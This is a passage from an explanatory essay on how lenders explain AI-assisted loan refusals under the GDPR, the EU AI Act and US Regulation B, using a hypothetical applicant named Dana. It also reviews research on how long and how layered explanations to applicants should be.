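Austrian law generally denied people access to information about themselves if it would reveal a company's trade secret. The Court held that such a blanket rule is incompatible with the GDPR. Secrecy can limit the answer, but it can't justify withholding all information. A company that believes an answer contains a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the applicant can see.

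The judgment doesn't cover a company that doesn't have the information. If Dana's bank uses a closed reasoning model, it may have only a summary of the trace, so it couldn't give a judge the original. The bank could still test the model with different figures and report the results. That would be closer to what the Court suggested than a trace would be, and wouldn't require the developer to reveal anything.

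### The right in the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is better suited to a decision in which an officer took part. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person has a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The trade association Leaseurope notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

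Dana would make her request to the bank, not to the company that developed the model. She could ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and the main grounds for it. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it may add little to the GDPR for fully automated decisions.

She can't use it yet. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these rules apply to credit systems from 2 December 2027. Until the classification rules apply, no system counts as high-risk, so Article 86 has no practical effect. The European Commission explained this to member states while the amendment was still a proposal, in a presentation reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025).

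Some applicants may wait much longer. The amended Act covers high-risk systems that were in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption applies to a system's type and model, so a bank could apparently install another copy of an older product in 2028 and still be exempt. If the exemption also removes the right to an explanation, as the wording suggests, whether Dana has that right in 2028 would depend on the age of her bank's software. The amendment doesn't specify whether replacing the language model inside a lending system would be a significant change, though it's hard to see how it could be minor.

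### Three texts for one refusal

Suppose Dana's first bank could send her one of three texts about its decision. The first is the ten-step reasoning trace, from "Salary 4,000 a month" to "No exception. Refuse." The second is a polite generic letter:

> Thank you for applying. After careful consideration, we regret that your application did not meet our lending criteria. We appreciate your interest and wish you every success.

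The third gives specific reasons:

> We refused your application because your debt payments would take 45% of your income, above our 40% guideline, and you have been in your job for only 14 months. We left out a €500 bonus because it appears on only one payslip. If you had shown that it was monthly, we would have approved the loan.

The table applies each set of rules to all three texts, as if every set covered her case. No court or regulator has ruled on texts like these.

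| | Regulation B | GDPR, Articles 12 and 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Probably fails, because it doesn't identify the principal reasons | Probably fails, because it isn't clear or concise | Probably fails, because it isn't clear |
| Generic letter | Fails, because it isn't specific | Fails, because it doesn't explain how the bank used her data | Fails, because it omits the AI system and the main elements |
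| Specific letter | Passes if the reasons are accurate | Close, but should identify the other data used | Needs a sentence on what the AI system did |

The trace contains the bank's reasons, but Dana would have to find them. It also contains a statement that the model later rejected, that she is within the guideline. Ten lines might be short enough for a court, but real traces can run to many pages. Those would resemble the detailed description of every step that the Court of Justice rejected. A trace may also fail to record what the model did, as the experiments with planted hints showed.

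The generic letter fails under all three sets of rules, even though it is the easiest of the three letters to read and would score well on politeness and sentiment.

The specific letter goes beyond what Regulation B requires, since a US lender could leave out the percentages and the bonus. For the GDPR, the bank should also list her payment record and any other personal data the model used. It should test the letter's last sentence by running the model with the bonus included. Even a good explanation of the main reasons may not reveal that a machine was involved, so for Article 86 the bank could add, "Our software recommended refusal, and a loan officer made the final decision."

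### Must the stated reason be the real one?

Suppose every figure in the specific letter is correct, but the model would have approved Dana if she had lived at a different postcode. The letter would be plausible but would leave out what decided her case.

Under US law, such a letter should fail. The commentary requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose the actual reasons even when the applicant may not see their relevance. The commentary gives the example of "age of automobile", and the same rule applies to a postcode. The case against the letter is weaker if a reasoning model counts as a judgmental system, because the reasons must then describe factors that the decision-maker actually reviewed, and the bank could point out that the model did review her debts. But the reasons must still be the principal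 ones, and a factor isn't necessarily a principal reason just because it was in the file.

The GDPR judgment likewise requires the explanation to cover the procedure "actually applied". The agency's information about CK didn't match the assessment behind the refusal. The Court held that if the Vienna court confirmed the mismatch, the agency would have to explain how it reached the real result.

However, a bank could follow the Court's suggestion about different data and still leave out a decisive factor. It might find that either a monthly bonus or a different postcode would have got Dana the loan. A letter that mentioned only the bonus would be true. The bank must also let her understand which data the system used, so the letter should include the postcode, but perhaps only as one item in a list, with no indication that it was decisive.

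Article 86 uses the word "meaningful" but not "actual". A court could interpret "meaningful" as it was interpreted in CK's case, which would mean Article 86 also requires the real reasons. A court is unlikely to decide this before the right takes practical effect.

These rules apply to a language model's text just as they do to a person's, so fluent wording doesn't excuse a false reason. If a model turns a correct attribution into a letter that presents a factor that helped Dana as a reason for refusing her, the lender has given her a wrong reason. Small models often made this mistake in the experiments on such letters. Shortening the letter to "length of employment" would hide the mistake without correcting it, because that factor raised her score and so can't be a reason for the refusal.

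The rules also don't specify what would count as proof, including whether a bank may rely on a model's own explanation, how closely an attribution has to match the credit model, or how many alternative inputs the bank has to test. If Dana challenged her letter, the bank's best evidence would probably be a record of what the model did when someone changed her debts, time in the job, bonus and postcode.

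## How short can an explanation of a refusal be?

Lenders have a lot of freedom over the length of a refusal letter. A letter with fewer reasons is quicker to read but explains less of the decision. When a model simply adds up its factors, the bank can calculate how much of the decision goes unexplained when it leaves out a reason. The bank still has to decide which reasons to keep, which depends on what Dana will do with the letter.

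### Fourteen factors and one line

Suppose Dana applies to a third bank. Its model adds up fourteen factors, all of which count against her, and refuses anyone whose total is above 2.0. Dana's total is 2.4, which is 0.4 over the limit. One of the factors is "recent enquiries", the checks other lenders made on her credit record when she applied to them.

| Factor | Adds to the total | Share explained so far | Total without this factor | Decision without it |
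|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments | 0.9 | 38% | 1.5 | Approve |
| Short credit history | 0.5 | 58% | 1.9 | Approve |
| Size of the loan | 0.3 | 71% | 2.1 | Refuse |
| Recent enquiries | 0.2 | 79% | 2.2 | Refuse |
| Ten minor factors together | 0.5 | 100% | 1.9 | Approve |

A letter that gives two reasons covers 1.4 of the 2.4, or 58 percent, and a letter that gives four covers 79 percent. Each minor factor after that adds only about 2 percentage points, which fits the US advice that more than four reasons seldom help an applicant.

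Coverage doesn't show which reasons decided the case. If $S$ is the set of factors in the letter and $\phi_i$ is what each factor adds, there are two separate calculations:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i}{2.4} \qquad\qquad \text{removing } S \text{ reverses the refusal if } \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \ge 0.4$$

Removing the debt factor reverses the decision, but removing only the loan-size factor doesn't. A letter that gave the size of the loan as a reason would be accurate, but Dana could be refused again if she only borrowed less. Small factors can also matter in combination. The loan size and the enquiries add up to 0.5, so removing both would get her the mortgage. The four largest factors come to only 1.9, so the bank would have approved her without the ten minor ones, which no short letter would mention.

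The sums are easy only because the model adds its factors independently. At Dana's second bank, heavy debts mattered more if the applicant had a new job, so the bank would have to rerun its model for each combination of factors.

### Which reason to keep

Suppose the third bank has room for only one reason. Debt payments contributed most to the decision, but Dana can't pay off her car loan for another two years, so that reason would give her little to act on.

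If she wants a mortgage sooner, she needs to know about the loan size and the enquiries. She could borrow €20,000 less, so that the loan's size no longer counts against her, and wait for the enquiries to drop off her record. (A smaller mortgage would also cut her monthly payments, so it would probably help by more than 0.3.) These are the third and fourth largest factors, so a letter that gave only the two largest would leave out both.

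The applicant's credit history is the reason most worth contesting. The bank's record starts two years ago, when she changed her name, and omits eight earlier years. Correcting that mistake alone would reverse the refusal, but if the letter mentioned only debts, she would have no reason to check her credit history.

A bank that lists reasons by size has chosen to explain its decision, which may not be what the applicant needs most. There is a good argument for first listing facts the applicant can dispute, because Dana may have only a few weeks to challenge the refusal and nobody at the bank knows about her earlier name. But most applicants probably have no mistake to correct and would get more from advice on what to change.

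A short letter can also suggest things it doesn't state. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) warns that people infer incorrect information that an explanation never conveyed, and proposes pairing explanations so that one makes up for the other's gaps. If Dana reads that the bank refused her because of her debts, she may conclude that the rest of her file was fine and that clearing the debts would be enough. Clearing them would be enough at this bank, where the line is at 2.0. If the line were at 1.4, the same letter would mislead her, because her total without the debts, 1.5, would still be over it.

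### Do longer explanations help?

An early study found little support for aiming for a medium length. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people song recommendations with printed explanations. They varied completeness, which is how much of the system an explanation describes, separately from soundness, which is how true each part of it is. Most people who got a medium amount of both understood the system poorly, though the researchers had expected that version to work best. Three of the four best scores came from people with the most complete and most sound explanations.

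Only four or five people read each version, in sessions of up to two hours, and a researcher asked them after every song why the system had chosen it, whereas Dana might spend two minutes on a letter. The study also advises designers to reduce soundness before completeness if users find full explanations too much effort. A music service can do that, but a bank can't, because the reasons it gives have to be accurate.

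Later experiments tested how length affects readers by having people apply written rules about which foods or medicines would suit invented aliens. Longer rules slowed them down by around 10 seconds, and new defined terms by around 20, but neither had a clear effect on accuracy. If letters work the same way, a term like "debt-to-income ratio" could take Dana more effort to read than an extra line of plain text.

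Since then, language models have made long explanations very easy to produce. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how such explanations affect people's confidence. In one set of experiments, 179 people estimated the chance that a model's answer was right. Some explanations were long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some were short (a median of 24 to 34), and others were bare statements of about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

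People grew more confident in the answer as explanations got longer, but they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that someone rates a right answer higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. That chance was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word statements, which isn't a meaningful difference.

Both figures are probably lower than they would be in normal use. The researchers had each explanation express low, medium or high confidence regardless of how confident the model was, which would mislead readers however long the explanation was. With the models' ordinary explanations, a separate group scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, so it contained useful information about their mistakes that was missing from their explanations.

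*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides weak evidence that a middle length works best. Twenty-four professionals judged 15 answers from a language model, each with an explanation, at lengths from 42 to 150 words. They caught an estimated 25 percent of the wrong answers in the shortest third, 54 percent in the middle third and 31 percent in the longest third. But only seven answers were wrong, two or three per group on average, so the middle group may have had easier questions. The researchers also sorted the answers by length afterwards and never compared long and short versions of the same answer.

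Other recent work suggests that extra prose can add persuasion but little else. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI system's predictions, and reliance rose at least as much for inaccurate predictions as for accurate ones. Persuasive explanations also made people slower. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, language models judged energy forecasts with and without a written explanation, and the explanation didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks. The paper attributes a rise in confidence to the presence of text rather than its content, though these readers weren't people.

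These studies don't support a specific word count, but they suggest that a bank should lengthen a letter only to add something Dana can check or use, and that a short text can hold much of that. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations averaging 135 words were better guides to a model's decisions than its 722-word traces.

### Detail on request

A bank can avoid choosing a single length by sending Dana a short statement with the option to open the rest. Designers call this progressive disclosure. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) describes a test in which 32 people read about the data behind a property recommendation tool and then wrote a critique of it. They read either a summary or a detailed explanation, shown all at once or in stages.

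People who got the details in stages wrote the best critiques and reported about as much mental effort as those who read summaries. People who got all the details at once didn't consistently do better than those who read summaries. People felt most comfortable with summaries, so choosing a design by a satisfaction survey would have led to a worse one. But each group had only about eight people, and the published account is a project page that gives no scores.

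In a larger study, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), 125 students checked solutions to school mathematics problems. One group read the reasoning as ordinary text. The others used interactive versions that showed the problem and a summary of its facts alongside the reasoning, marked each quantity in matching colours, and had buttons for moving between steps.

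| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines like a computer program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than ordinary text on both measures of accuracy. The differences in time weren't significant, although the abstract presents the interactive formats as faster.

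Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who always answered "incorrect" would have scored 90 percent, higher than any group scored. The results for locating the faulty step are more convincing, because students couldn't do that by giving the same verdict every time. But because each student saw only one correct solution, the study can't show whether the interactive formats also made students doubt sound reasoning. It also can't separate the effect of the buttons from that of the colours and the summary.

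*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) goes further by letting readers question individual steps. Each step contains everything a reader needs to check it, and clicking on it highlights the earlier steps it depends on. If a reader objects to a step, the model keeps the steps before it and redoes the rest. At Dana's first bank, a loan officer could object to the step that left out Dana's bonus, and the model would redo the calculation from there.

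In a test with 80 people, those who used this design rated it easier and more useful than ordinary reasoning, but they didn't perform better. They judged 62 percent of answers correctly, compared with 68 percent for those who used the ordinary version. Among people who had spotted at least one mistake, feedback led to a corrected answer 36 percent of the time with this design and 60 percent with the ordinary version. Neither difference was significant, and the second comparison involved only 37 people.

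Length is one possible reason for the different results. Zhou and colleagues rearranged the same reasoning, while Schröppel's self-contained steps made the model's output about three times as long. Schröppel suggests the added length may have cancelled out the benefits. The tests also differed in how often the model was wrong; in Schröppel's, half of the model's answers were correct. A bank would be safer dividing up an explanation it already has than writing a longer one to make it interactive.

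### Who opens the detail?

Layering helps only if people open the layers they need. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) recorded how people used layered explanations of software security flaws. Six of the 16 people opened the optional "deep dive", while 12 opened explanations of individual steps, 134 times in all. The paper concludes that the short version was enough for most findings. That may be true, but people who misunderstood the short version without realising it would also have left the deep dive closed.

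People may pay more attention to something when they have to click to see it. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) tested ways of showing a chatbot's sources on 372 people. Those who had to click to reveal the sources read them most often and for longest, about 69 seconds in total. In a similar experiment, *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), people were also most likely to click through to the original documents when they had to expand a list first. But they clicked through only 0.85 times on average, and most never did, so a bank can't count on most applicants reaching the underlying record.

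*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that the people who skip the detail are the ones who already understand and so don't need it. In the study, 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers used a dashboard that showed how fairly a job-matching system treated different groups. They could open graphs, definitions and other detail. Most correctly named the worst-treated group, but the median score on a test of understanding was only 43 percent, up from 40 percent before the tasks.

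How well people thought they understood depended on their prior familiarity with the subject, and didn't match their actual understanding. Someone who feels sure of a subject may therefore skip detail that would have corrected them. Clicking more didn't predict better understanding either, so a bank couldn't use click records to show that its customers understood their letters.

A bank can't easily guess who wants more detail. *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail* (2025) found no relationship between how well people knew an app and how much detail they wanted in its explanations. Most people preferred short texts with moderate detail.

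None of these studies involved people who had just been refused a loan. Dana has more reason to read on than someone testing a dashboard, but she may be upset, short of time or reading in a second language. More importantly, she can't know that she needs the page on her credit history if the first page mentions only debts. A bank could measure how much this matters by printing the data in half its letters and linking to it in the rest, then comparing how many mistakes applicants report.

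### What should survive every cut

The part of the letter that everyone sees should keep the reasons that determined the refusal, the data behind them, any uncertainty that could affect the result, and how to challenge it.

The operative reasons are those that would have changed the decision if they had been different, alone or in a small combination. If the letter leaves them out, Dana could follow every hint in it and still be refused again. Her operative reasons are her debts, her credit history, and the loan size combined with the enquiries. An applicant who is far from approval may have no single operative reason, in which case the letter should give the smallest combination that would have changed the decision. The bank should find these reasons by running the model again with different inputs, because a list of the largest factors or the model's own account of its decision can miss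 them.

Dana needs to see the data because she can't correct a figure she hasn't seen. "Short credit history" sounds like a judgement, but she would know that "your credit record goes back two years" is wrong. A list of the factors also leaves her less to guess, though it won't stop her guessing altogether. All 17 people in the music study had a complete list of what the system used, yet all of them assumed at some point that it used other information, such as the tone of the singer's voice. Fourteen factors are too many for the first page, so the full list can go on the next one, but the figures behind the operative reasons should stay with those reasons. The bank shouldn't fill the space it saves with disclaimers, which can crowd out the factors that mattered.

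An explanation should mention any doubt that could reverse the decision. A bank might prefer to leave it out because admitting doubt invites complaints, but the bank ought to hear those complaints. Steyvers and colleagues found that people respond to wording such as "I am not sure". In cases where the wording matched the model's real confidence, people were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Their own answers were no more accurate, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. Dana, however, knows her own history, so a specific doubt gives her something to resolve. A percentage would be less useful. In the music study, only two people mentioned the system's stated certainty, once each.

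The letter should still explain how to challenge the decision, because the other three items may be wrong. If the bank has misidentified the reasons or missed a doubt, Dana can still get the mistake corrected if she knows whom to contact and by when. She can't work out the deadline from the rest of the letter, and stating it takes only a few words. Contact details alone would be a poor substitute for reasons, though, because she would have nothing specific to dispute.

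All four fit into a fairly short letter:

> We refused your mortgage mainly because debt payments would take 45% of your income and your credit record goes back only two years. We would have approved a loan €20,000 smaller if you had made no recent credit applications. The credit agency searched only under your current name, so your record may go back further. You can correct our figures or ask a person to review the decision if you reply by 30 June. All the data we used is on the next page.

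The letter has 78 words and names the factors behind 79 percent of Dana's total. The bank could shorten it to 53 words by cutting the sentence about the smaller loan and the pointer to the next page. Dana would then not learn of her quickest way to a mortgage, but she could still find the mistake about her name.
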